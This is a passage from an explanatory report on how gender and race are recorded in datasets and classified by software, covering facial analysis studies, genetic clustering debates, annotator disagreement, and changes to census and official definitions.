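| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% |

The team entered 0% for these people without needing to measure anything, because no available output could have been right. The other figures come from tests of 2019 products on photographs that people had chosen to post, after the team removed any with obscured faces or heavy filters. The hashtags also overlap, because a transgender man may just write #man.

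The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity* drew the conclusion in its title from this study, but the table contradicts it. Software that detected sex assigned at birth would have labelled nearly all the transgender women male, but these services labelled about 87% of them female. For transgender people, the output matched identity much more often than the birth record. The most likely explanation is that the software responded to how people looked, which hormones, make-up and a haircut can all change, and detected neither sex assigned at birth nor identity.

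The Cato Institute, an American think tank, replies more convincingly that these systems measure physical features, not what is in someone's mind, so a label can't show that a person is wrong about their own gender. That's true, but most developers call the output "gender". If they called it "looks masculine to this software", much of the dispute over accuracy would disappear.

### From silence to a disclaimer

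Researchers who study bias in language software have the same problem in a different form, because words have genders too. *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveyed nearly 200 articles on gender bias in language processing. Most never defined gender, even when they defined bias carefully. Many mixed up bodily sex, social gender and the gender of words, and almost none used a model of gender that included non-binary people. More of the later articles acknowledged that gender is complicated, but few accounted for it.

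That's still roughly how things stand. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from the previous ten years. Of the 151 that dealt with gender, 138 treated it as purely binary, and 114 of those 138 listed this as a limitation. So about five in six admitted the problem and went ahead anyway. In Keyes's sample of 12 papers that used gender recognition, nobody had admitted it. (The two reviews cover different fields, so they aren't a clean before and after.)

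Researchers usually justified recording only two genders by saying that the available datasets had only two labels. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (October 2026), for example, compares official US employment figures with the genders that language models give to workers in stories. The figures have categories only for men and women, so the researchers used the same two. One agency's choice of categories thus limits what later researchers can compare, whatever they believe about gender.

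Some recent papers define gender more carefully. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) defines it as the category that a model attributes to an imaginary writer, and states explicitly that it does not measure sex. *GKnow* (2026) uses "masculine" and "feminine" only for the gender of words. Neither definition would suit a census, but readers can tell what the numbers refer to.

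CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, is a standard dataset for training and testing face software. It has 40 yes-or-no columns, such as "Smiling" and "Wearing Necktie". Its only column for gender is "Male", which is 1 or 0. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the labels are based on how people looked, and that the documentation has little information about who assigned them or what happened in ambiguous cases. A 0 means "not male". Researchers read it as "female", but nobody can tell from the file whether a 0 means an annotator saw a woman or just couldn't decide.

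CelebA is typical in this respect. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) used eight face datasets, all of which label gender with one of two values. The people photographed chose their own labels only in the Chicago Face Database, which supplied 1,441 of the roughly 104,000 images. The datasets' curators labelled the rest. Like many researchers, the team says its results concern "perceived gender".

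### Why a third value doesn't fix the column

The obvious way to fix a two-value gender column is to add a third value. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tried this while studying how image generators depict men and women. The study used five generators to make about 3.2 million pictures from prompts such as "a person who is mowing the lawn". Another model then labelled each person in them "female", "male" or "unclear". On a separate set of 229 photographs, its labels matched those of human annotators 228 times.

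They then repeated the labelling with "nonbinary" as an extra option. The model applied that label to 332 of the 5,675,715 boxes, each drawn around one person, or about one in 17,000.

This result doesn't measure how many people are non-binary, because the people in the pictures aren't real. It could mean that the generators rarely produce people who look androgynous, or that the labelling model rarely uses the word "non-binary". A more basic problem is that non-binary people don't share a look that a model could recognise. To train a classifier to find them, someone would have to choose a look, perhaps short hair with earrings, and the classifier would then miss Andrea and mislabel many cisgender women.

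The way classifiers calculate scores adds a technical obstacle to recording someone as neither female nor male, or as both. One service that Scheuerman and colleagues examined gave two confidence values that added up to 1, such as 0.00001 for female and 0.99999 for male. At least one value must therefore be 0.5 or more, even for a face that looks like neither. Clarifai scored a young woman standing next to a statue 0.500002 female and 0.49997 male, so the column would record her as female. Its image labels, which are scored independently, gave the same picture 0.91 for "boy" and 0.904 for "girl". Adding a third category would split the total of 1 three ways, but the categories would still exclude each other.

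In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado finds a similar structure in methods that measure bias from word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing words. These methods typically draw a line from words like "he" to words like "she" and measure where other words fall along it. Moving towards one end means moving away from the other, so the only place for a third gender is the middle, alongside words unrelated to gender, such as "table".

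A third option does more good on a form that people fill in themselves. Andrea could answer a question about identity truthfully instead of having to choose a false answer. But the option wouldn't help a transgender woman who ticks "female" on a form from a clinic that wants to know about her prostate, because she and the clinic understand the question differently. An "X" can also mean non-binary, intersex (having sex characteristics that don't all fit the usual male or female pattern), unknown or unwilling to say, so it may group people who have little in common.

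Accidental answers can also make up much of a small category. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 people are non-binary and all of them tick the "non-binary" box. If just 0.5% of the other 99,500 tick it by accident, that adds about 498 people, so about half of the group will be errors. An accurate label therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable category, though survey designers can reduce the errors, for instance by asking people to confirm their answer.

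Adding more gender categories would still leave some people out. Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish people whom a system has misclassified, but could move to a better category, from people who reject any such classification. They propose letting users in the first group correct the software, but they don't have a solution for the second group.

### Should software guess at all?

Keyes thinks a system that assigns gender without asking is wrong in principle, because what a person knows about their own gender takes priority over what others assign. Better categories would not fix this, nor would training data that include many transgender people. Keyes recommends that designers identify what they were using gender as a proxy for. An advertiser who wants to sell dresses, for example, can use people's interest in dresses instead of their gender.

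That advice is good even for someone who rejects the theory behind it, because it removes a poor proxy. The complete ban is harder to defend. Discrimination often depends on what other people perceive, and an employer can turn Andrea down for looking like a man without asking about Andrea's identity. Girrbach and colleagues also make a fair argument that generated pictures can be labelled, because an invented person has no identity to get wrong. Even Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham wrote in *Gender is personal* (2018) that they didn't necessarily conclude that developers should abandon these algorithms.

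An intermediate proposal is to describe only what is visible. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman and his co-authors would like companies to replace gender labels with ones such as "long hair" or "make-up". These labels can apply whatever the person's gender, but they may still reveal it. In CelebA, the correlation between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male" is −0.79, so a model can usually predict the second label from the first. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined whether such descriptions carry gender associations of their own.

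### When two values are good enough

A column can be too simple for Andrea and still do its job in a large survey. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of men and women, a share e of each group ends up in the wrong column, and the misplaced people earn what is typical for their own group. Then

measured pay gap = (1 − 2e) × true pay gap

Hamidi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.6% of Americans are transgender. Even if all of them were recorded under the wrong value, a true gap of $1,000 between men and women would shrink only to $988. Most surveys have larger errors from other causes.

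The same formula gives a much larger error for gender recognition. In the Twitter comparison, the software's labels didn't match how about 16% of users described themselves. At that rate, the $1,000 gap would appear as $680, which could make a policy look far more successful than it was. The method used to fill the column can therefore matter more than the number of values the column allows.

Researchers can also use a two-value gender column, crude as it is, to find double standards in a dataset that they could not see without it. In CelebA, Park and He found that faces labelled female were labelled "Attractive" more often than those labelled male, but that signs of age and masculine features counted against the female faces much more heavily.

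These defences work for averages over large groups, but not for a study of transgender people's pay, since a single two-valued column can't identify whom to study. Nor do they justify using the column to make decisions about individuals, because an error that barely affects the national average still leaves that person's record wrong.

### Would it be better to record sex?

Some people think datasets should record sex, which they regard as binary, instead of gender. They usually appeal to reproduction. Human bodies develop to produce either eggs or sperm, there is no third type of reproductive cell, and intersex conditions are variations in how the two kinds of body develop. On this view, male and female are among the best examples of natural kinds in biology. A medical dataset that replaces sex with identity will lose information about pregnancy, prostate cancer and much else.

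Critics reply that doctors use "sex" for a cluster of features, including chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, and that these don't always agree in one person. Both sides can be right about the biology, because there are two sexes if sex means the type of reproductive cell, but some people are mixed cases if it means the whole cluster. A hospital that adjusts a drug dose for body weight or hormone levels needs those measurements, and two patients with the same letter in the sex column may differ on both.

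The argument for recording sex also doesn't justify most existing columns. The "Male" column in CelebA records strangers' impressions of celebrities whose sex nobody verified. Someone who firmly believes in two sexes has as much reason as Keyes to object to treating it as anything more. They agree that a column shouldn't combine sex and gender, though they disagree about which one matters.

### Official definitions

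Governments and official bodies have to define gender, and their definitions differ. The World Health Organization, as quoted by Quaresmini and Zanotti, defines it as the socially constructed characteristics of women, men, girls and boys, including norms and roles. Quaresmini and Zanotti then treat gender as how people see themselves. This differs from the WHO definition because a woman can reject every norm her society has for women and still see herself as a woman.

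In 2022 a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine described both sex and gender as having several dimensions. It advised the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, to collect gender by default and to ask about sex when bodily traits were relevant, as in cancer screening.

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 defined sex as a person's unchangeable classification as male or female from conception, based on which reproductive cell their sex produces. It directed federal agencies to use this definition and to stop asking about gender identity on their forms.

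In Britain, the sociologist Alice Sullivan published a government-commissioned review in March 2025. It recommended that public bodies record biological sex by default, ask about gender identity in a separate question if they need it, and avoid the word "gender" in questions because people understand it in different ways. The following month the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, but the ruling interprets only that Act and doesn't specify what surveys should ask.

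Under the National Academies' default, Andrea's entry would be "non-binary". The executive order would make it "female". Sullivan's approach would record "female" in one column and, where there was a reason to ask, "non-binary" in another. Nothing about Andrea differs between these cases, so the entry depends partly on a decision about which fact to record. That decision doesn't change what the midwife saw or how Andrea would answer. But an analyst who compares "gender" in a file from 2023 with "sex" in one from 2026 could see an apparent change in thousands of people that was due only to the different question.

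## Whether racial categories in data are natural kinds

A race column, like a gender column, can use one heading for what people call themselves, what strangers see and what a clerk wrote down. Race also raises the question of whether the categories themselves are natural. Zhao and colleagues warned dataset curators that by using racial categories they may endorse the fallacy that racial groups are natural rather than social. Some philosophers and geneticists think that racial groups are natural in at least one sense, so the warning needs a supporting argument.

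### What a natural race would have to be

Gold counts as a natural kind because of its atomic structure, and philosophers call a defining property like that an *essence*. If races had essences, every member of a race would share some hidden property that nobody else had, and it would explain their other features. Nineteenth-century race scientists thought those features included character and intelligence. Nobody has found such a property, and even philosophers who defend biological races generally accept that no set of genes belongs to all and only the members of a race.

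Tigers don't have an essence of this sort either, because an albino tiger with three legs is still a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore proposed a looser standard. A natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. Stripes, size and hunting habits go together in tigers mainly because tigers breed with other tigers, so knowing that an animal is a tiger lets us predict a lot about it.

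Boyd's standard makes the dispute about race easier to test, because researchers can ask how many properties cluster by race and what keeps them together. The mechanism might be biological, such as oceans that kept populations from mixing, or social, such as laws about where people could live.

### Sceptics, constructionists and defenders

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in 1985 that race has no biological basis. In his view, people who spoke of races meant groups with an inherited essence that explained both looks and behaviour, and no groups fit that description. He accepts that there are racial identities, because people whom others label as Black or white come to think of themselves that way. Similarly, some women were treated as witches by their neighbours even though witches never existed. Naomi Zack, another sceptic, pointed to mixed ancestry in *Race and Mixed Race* (1993).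 American custom counted a child with one Black and one white parent as Black, a rule that no biological principle would produce, since the child inherits equally from both.

Sally Haslanger thinks that races exist but are social. In her account, a group is a race if society treats its members as subordinate or privileged and picks them out by bodily features that people take as signs of ancestry from some region. If the hierarchy disappeared, the races would too, even though everyone's skin would stay the same colour. One objection is that many people would expect to keep their race in a society that treated everyone equally.

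Robin Andreasen defended a biological view in 1998, proposing that races are branches of the human family tree, each descended from a population that bred mostly within itself. These branches needn't match everyday racial categories, and Andreasen thought migration and intermarriage were dissolving them. Michael Hardimon defends a "minimalist" concept in *Rethinking Race* (2017), on which a race is a group with a distinctive pattern of visible features and a common ancestry and geographical origin. He explicitly leaves character and intelligence out of the definition.

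These disagreements are partly about what the word "race" means. Appiah and Hardimon could agree about the frequency of every gene in every country and still disagree about whether a group without an essence should be called a race. Quayshawn Spencer's defence depends more directly on genetics. As Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, he identified races with "human continental populations", which are possibly overlapping genetic clusters that population geneticists find useful. His later view allows several notions of race.

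### How much variation lies between races

Richard Lewontin, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, did the best-known calculation on this subject during a long bus trip to give a lecture, using books of published data, a table of logarithms and a hand calculator. Novembre (2022) retells the story in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*.

Lewontin worried that skin colour gives a misleading impression of how different races are. People used skin colour to define the races in the first place, so it was bound to vary a lot between them. He looked instead at 17 genetic systems, including the major blood groups, for which people could carry different variants. He sorted the world's populations into seven races and asked where the variation lay:

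| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Between people in the same population | 85.4% |
| Between populations of the same race | 8.3% |
| Between races | 6.3% |

Lewontin's method came from information theory, and Novembre illustrates the result with a message that specifies which variant a person carries. If the receiver already knows the person's race, the message can be 6.3% shorter on average. For most genes, a race label gives very little information. Skin colour differs from most genes in that about 91% of its variation lies between populations, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the genome.

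In 1972 Lewontin concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance". He admitted that his boundaries between races were arbitrary, and a later study that made different choices attributed 12% of human genetic variation to differences between races. Estimates of the share within populations have been more consistent, with most studies finding between 80% and 95%.

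### Many weak clues

The statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards (2003) attacked that conclusion 31 years later in *Human genetic diversity*. He accepted Lewontin's figures but argued that they don't show whether genes can reveal which group a person comes from. Lewontin had looked at each *locus*, or place in the genome, separately. Edwards pointed out that much of the information about group membership is in how the loci vary together.

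Suppose two groups are the same size, and 30% of one and 70% of the other have a certain variant. A yes-or-no trait with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance within each group is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Half of the combined population has the variant, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The share of variation within groups is therefore 0.21/0.25, or 84%, close to Lewontin's figure. Anyone who guesses people's groups from this variant alone will misclassify 30% of them.

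Now suppose there are many such variants, and that within each group they are independent of one another. The best method is to count how many a person has. With 20 variants, people in the first group have 6 on average and people in the second have 14, so we assign anyone with more than 10 to the second group and toss a coin for those with exactly 10. The errors shrink quickly:

| Variants counted | People in the wrong group |
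|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 3.3% |
| 100 | about 1 in 64,000 |

In every row, 84% of the variation at each locus is within the groups. The method also works without knowing the groups in advance. With 100 variants, two people from the same group match at 58 of them on average, and two people from different groups match at 42, so a computer could sort everyone into two clusters by comparing pairs.

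Edwards was right about this, and his point matters because journalists and even scientific journals had used Lewontin's figure to claim that nobody can predict a person's race from their genes. But Novembre argues that the two men were answering different questions. Lewontin asked how much a race label reveals about a typical gene, which is very little, while Edwards asked how much all the genes together reveal about a person's group, which is a great deal. Lewontin himself wrote that nobody would mistake a Finn for an Australian Aborigine.

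Edwards also warned against basing moral equality on genetic similarity. If people are equal because they are genetically alike, any difference geneticists discover becomes an argument for treating them unequally.

### Five clusters, or six, or fourteen

Rosenberg, Pritchard and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic Structure of Human Populations*, studied 1,056 people from 52 populations at 377 loci. Between 93% and 95% of the genetic variation was within populations, and only 3% to 5% was between major groups. The software identified six main clusters without using data on where people came from, and five of these corresponded to major geographical regions.

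This is weaker evidence for about five natural races than it looks, because the researchers choose the number of clusters, K, and the program, called Structure, finds the best way to divide people into that many. *The bioinformatics of genetic origins* describes what happened as K rose. When K was two, one cluster contained Africans, Europeans, Middle Easterners and Central and South Asians, and the other contained East Asians, Oceanians and Native Americans. Each increase split an existing cluster, and the sixth to appear was a single isolated population that few people would call one of the world's six races.

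The best-fitting number of clusters varies between samples. *An ancestry informative marker set for determining continental origin* tested markers on 1,620 people and found that nine clusters fitted best, by a small margin. *Population Genomics and the Statistical Values of Race* reports that Tishkoff and colleagues found 14. The creators of Structure warned that for real populations there may be no natural answer to which number of clusters, K, is correct.

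Edwards's arithmetic explains why genetic data can sort people into so many different groupings. If each variant had a frequency of 45% in one village and 55% in a neighbouring one, about 99% of the variation would be within the villages, and assigning people by a single variant would put 45% of them in the wrong village. Using 1,000 independent variants would misplace fewer than one person in 1,000. In 1976 Spielman and Smouse used several loci to assign Amazonian people to villages, or clusters of villages, much better than chance. If being genetically classifiable were enough to make a group a race, each of these villages or clusters could be one.

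A defender of biological races can reply that natural kinds often come in levels. Tigers, cats and mammals are all natural groups, and nobody has to choose between them. So the existence of many partitions doesn't prove that none is natural. But anyone who thinks one level gives the list of human races needs a further reason to prefer that level.

Spencer's reason was that the five clusters match the races Americans already talk about. *The risk of biological race* objects that the match is imperfect. The clusters put South Asians with Europeans, while the US census puts them with Chinese and Japanese people under "Asian". The person in the invented row from the start of this report could therefore be correctly recorded as "Asian" and belong to the same genetic cluster as someone recorded as "White". Even if the census is describing a natural group badly, as a defender could say, the census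 column isn't a record of that group.

Geneticists have also argued about whether the clusters are real. In 2004 David Serre and Svante Pääbo suggested that the clusters came partly from how Rosenberg's team had chosen its samples, according to *Re-situations of scientific knowledge*. If genes change gradually from place to place, and researchers sample only a few distant places, the people sampled will fall into separate clusters. Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005) analyzed more loci in their reply, *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*. They found that genetic differences mostly increase gradually with distance but jump slightly at barriers such as oceans, and that these jumps produce the clusters.

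The clusters reflect something about human history, and oceans qualify as the kind of mechanism Boyd wanted. His standard also depends on how much else membership predicts, and it predicts little about a typical gene. This evidence is consistent with the existence of Hardimon's minimalist races, but it doesn't support the essences that Appiah attacked.

### Race in an X-ray

The same reasoning applies to a result in medical AI. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. On X-rays the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They still did well when the researchers blurred or filtered the images so heavily that a human expert could barely recognise them as X-rays.

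The team tested several likely explanations, including body mass index, breast density and disease, and none accounted for more than a small part of the models' success. A model can combine hundreds of faint clues, as Edwards combined variants, and those clues could have different causes, including ancestry, living conditions that affect the body, and differences in how hospitals take and process scans. The models' success therefore doesn't prove that race is a biological fact, although some people took it that way.

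The researchers also gave the models the racial categories, and a model's ability to reproduce labels doesn't show that those labels are the right ones. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a model could identify almost perfectly which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray, though nobody thinks that one hospital's patients are a natural kind.

Removing the race column from a medical imaging dataset doesn't remove information about race from the images, so a model could treat patients differently by race without its developers noticing.

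### Race as something other people assign

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that researchers who test algorithms for bias usually treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, with a handful of possible values. Hanna and colleagues argue that race is better understood as a relation between people and the institutions around them. Treating it as an attribute also encourages people to look for causes in the wrong place. The hospital's Black patients, for example, cost less to treat than equally ill White patients. Someone who thinks of race as a property of the patient may ask what is different about Black patients, when the more useful question is what kept them from getting care.

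Hanna and colleagues also point out that "race" covers several things that researchers can measure separately, including the identity people would give in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race strangers see them as, and the race they think strangers see them as. Researchers studying discrimination in public places need to know what strangers see, while those studying voting are probably better off using people's own identity. In one comparison that Hanna and colleagues cite, five ways of recording race led to five different conclusions about inequality.

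Even famous datasets don't record how each person's race was decided. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, became the standard example of algorithmic bias after journalists at ProPublica compared its scores for Black and white defendants. The race labels came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had decided each defendant's race, he didn't know.

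Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe race as an *ascribed* status, one that other people and institutions assign. They treat each label as an event at a particular time and place, so a dataset should record who assigned the label, when, and in what circumstances.

Until 1952, immigrants' right to become US citizens depended on race, and for most of that time being white was the main way to qualify. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". The next year the Court apparently no longer treated this scientific category as decisive. It accepted that Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, was Caucasian, but refused him citizenship because it decided that he wasn't white.

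Treating race as fixed will give the right value for most Americans in most surveys. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, describes race as something that usually doesn't change for an individual but depends on context. Benthall and Haynes cite a study in which people's recorded race shifted after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare, but they note that critics attribute the shifts to measurement error. Even when the recorded value is stable, that doesn't show it is a fact of nature, since most people's nationality doesn't change either.

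### A mechanism made of housing and schools

Benthall and Haynes also suggest that racial categories persist because people act on them. People assign others to races and then sort them into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. The separated groups have different opportunities, so some do better in life than others. Those differences make the categories look meaningful, so people continue to use them.

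This is a mechanism in Boyd's sense, although a social one. If it works as they describe, race could count as a kind by his standard, and a social scientist could use it to predict income or health quite well. But the predictions would depend on housing policy and school boundaries, and might fail in another country or century. Zhao and colleagues' warning would still apply to anyone who took the groups to be natural.

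Segregation has a standard measure, the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the town. D ranges from 0 (perfectly mixed) to 1 (completely separate). If a town has two neighbourhoods, and 80% of its white residents but 20% of its Black residents live in the northern one, then D = ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

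The formula needs a race label for every resident. Benthall and Haynes argue that using these labels treats race as a property of each person, but ignoring them hides the inequality and lets an algorithm reproduce it. They propose that software look for groups that live apart and differ in things like appearance, class and ancestry, without using official racial categories. Developers could then check whether their systems treat these groups fairly.

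Hanna and colleagues accept most of this account of the problem but disagree with the proposed solution. They argue that people would read the new "race-like" groups as races anyway, and that groups based on where people live may be of little use for studying courts or employers. They also insist that race is a social fact with real power. An employer who rejects Black applicants is using the old categories, and this discrimination would be harder to detect in a dataset without them.

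### Whether datasets agree on who is white

If races were obvious natural groups, different datasets should agree about who belongs to each. Khan and Fu (2021) tested this in *One Label, One Billion Faces* on four collections of photographs that researchers use to check face software for bias. All four had versions of the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian.

Khan and Fu trained a separate model on each collection, so that it would learn that collection's way of assigning race. They then tried each model on photographs from its own collection that it hadn't seen, and on the other three:

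| Trained on | Agreement with own labels | Agreement with the others' labels |
|---|---|---|
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |

With four categories of equal size, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the datasets clearly have a good deal in common. But the labels don't transfer perfectly, so a developer who makes software fair for "White" faces in one dataset can't assume it will be fair for "White" faces in another.

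The models' labels also agreed more for some categories than for others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement averaged 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Some people got conflicting labels in picture after picture, while others almost never did.

High agreement may not be good news, however. Khan and Fu suspected that the models agreed about Black faces because the datasets contained a narrow range of them. To check, they collected photographs of eight ethnic groups:

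| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and South East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

In each region the models agreed much more about one group than the other. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes, for example that a typical white person looks Icelandic. This is plausible, but each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, from sources as different as lists of athletes and travel photography.

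The models might also have disagreed only because each was trained on different faces, and one of the collections has just 800 people in it. To check this, they split each collection into three and trained a model on each part. Although these models had much less data, those from the same collection agreed with one another more, on average, than the four original models did, which suggests that the collections do follow different rules. The gap was fairly small. On FairFace photographs, for example, average agreement was 0.596 within collections and 0.549 between them. Parts of one collection also share the same sources and style of photograph, which could account for some of the gap.

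Perfect agreement would not have shown that the categories are natural kinds, because annotators can all learn the same convention. The experiment is better evidence against the weaker idea that anyone can tell a person's race just by looking at their face.

### How researchers choose the list

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers that mentioned race, published between 2018 and 2020 at the main conference on fairness in computing. Twenty-four of them used specific racial categories, in 14 different sets. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and white. Others divided people into white and non-white, or Black and non-Black, and eight papers had more than two categories. Two papers used skin tone instead.

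Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice, including nine of the 24 with specific categories. Only three explained what they had done with multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one put them under "other", and one left them out.

The reasons researchers did give were mostly practical. They used the categories that came with the data, merged small groups to get a large enough sample, or needed exactly two groups because their algorithm couldn't handle more. In one paper the data had no sensitive attributes at all, so the researchers used the first yes-or-no column instead. That was probably harmless for testing whether an algorithm runs, but it shows that they treated the groups as interchangeable.

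The 14 lists may differ for good reasons. Someone studying anti-Black discrimination, for example, may want to compare Black people with everyone else, and Abdu and colleagues accept that the relevant groups vary with the context. The missing explanations are a bigger problem, because without them a reader can't tell whether researchers chose their categories carefully or for convenience. The sample is several years old and comes from one conference, and one person did the coding. But Wang wrote in 2025 that research on fair machine learning still generally uses only Black and White.

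### How a constructed category can cause things

To call race socially constructed is to say that social practices created the categories or drew their boundaries, and could have drawn them differently. People sometimes take this to mean that race is imaginary, but socially constructed things can have effects that people can't ignore. For example, a debt exists only because of laws and promises, but someone can lose their house because of it.

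If racial categories are not natural kinds, the effects of race are harder to describe precisely. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent employers invented résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more interview invitations than those with Black-sounding names. The natural conclusion is that race caused the difference.

Researchers normally find what something causes by changing it and holding everything else constant. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that this can't be done with race if race is socially constructed, because a name like Jamal or the university on a résumé may be part of what makes someone Black in the eyes of society. Changing race while holding those parts constant would be like changing a ball from red to blue without changing its shade.

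Mossé and colleagues treat race as an *abstraction* over lower-level attributes, such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. They compare it to colour. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson ball because the ball is crimson, but also because the ball is red, and the second explanation is more informative. The two explanations belong in separate models, one for shades and one for colours, linked by a rule that translates crimson and scarlet into "red", and turquoise and cyan into "blue".

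The higher-level explanation works only if the two models give the same results. Changing crimson to turquoise must affect the bird in the same way as changing scarlet to cyan, or "red" isn't what matters to it. For the résumés, the corresponding condition is

P(interview | race 1) − P(interview | race 2) = P(interview | résumé 1) − P(interview | résumé 2)

where each probability is the chance of an interview after the researcher *sets* the race or the résumé. If this holds, an experiment that changes only names does measure an effect of race, even though race is nothing over and above names, ancestry, appearance and the rest.

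The condition may well fail. Suppose that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" lowers the chance of an interview by 3 percentage points, but changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 8. Both changes make an employer more likely to think the applicant is Black, so "the effect of race" has no single size until someone decides how to combine the two results. Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision is partly about values, because it depends on which kinds of unequal treatment count as discrimination. Some philosophers doubt that the effects of race are similar enough from one setting to another for the approach to work.

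The proposal answers the argument that a constructed category can't be a cause. A researcher can consistently say that race isn't a natural kind and that it kept an applicant from getting an interview. However, the proposal doesn't prove that any particular race column is a cause of anything.

### Who draws the boundaries

The US census shows most clearly how officials set the boundaries. The first census, in 1790, separated free white people, other free people and slaves. The 1890 census had "mulatto" and "quadroon" for people with different fractions of Black ancestry. The 1900 census dropped these categories, the 1910 and 1920 censuses used "mulatto" again, and the 1930 census removed it for good. Census takers were then supposed to record anyone with known African ancestry as "Negro".

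Census takers originally decided people's race by looking at them, but from 1960 people began to choose for themselves. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets statistical standards for the federal government, issued a standard list of racial categories, which schools and large companies also came to use. A revision in 1997 separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race, which the census first allowed in 2000.

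The Office revised the list again in March 2024. It added "Middle Eastern or North African", a group it had previously classified as "White". It also merged the question about Hispanic origin into the race question, making "Hispanic or Latino" one of seven categories. Federal agencies had until March 2029 to switch. In 2025 the Office gave them six more months, and that December its chief statistician said the Trump administration was reviewing the change. The Office could therefore revise the list again before every agency has adopted it.

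An American whose parents came from Iran is White under the 1997 list and Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 list, though neither their ancestry nor how strangers treat them changed in March 2024. An analyst who compares files from before and after the switch will see the White population shrink, and can't correct for this using the older file, because it doesn't show which of the people listed as White would have ticked the new box.

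## How annotators' disagreement becomes ground truth

Two annotators who apply the same list of categories to the same photograph often choose different ones, but the table has only one cell for the answer. Curators therefore need a rule for settling disagreements, and people who later train models on the data treat the settled answer as ground truth.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) applied such a rule to LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image generators and other models. The team wanted to test whether imbalances in the collection predict bias in models trained on it. To do that, they needed to know who was in the pictures, which nobody had recorded.

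### From web pictures to 200 million labels

The team first ran software that draws a box around each person in an image. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer reliably matched human ones. That left 199,931,986 boxes.

For gender, the team gave a sample of three million boxes to three models that answer questions about images. Each model could choose "female", "male", "mixed" (people of both genders in one box) or "unclear". All three agreed on "female", "male" or "unclear" for about 2.18 million boxes, or 73%. The team then sampled 25,000 of these boxes for each of those three labels and used most of them to train a faster classifier.

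One of the three models rarely chose the label "mixed," so the team replaced it with another model for that category. Even then, all three agreed on only 18,997 boxes, and the team took the other 6,003 from boxes where two of the three agreed. This was a sensible repair, since the replaced model was the oldest and weakest, and the team describes it openly. But the training data doesn't distinguish the "mixed" labels that all three models agreed on from those that only two did.

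For race and ethnicity, the team searched the captions for country names and related words, and took a million boxes for each of seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They made what they call subjective choices about which countries suggested which category. They started from the United Nations' list of regions, then moved Iran from South Asian to Middle Eastern, dropped Afghanistan and Israel, and added the United States to the list for Black.

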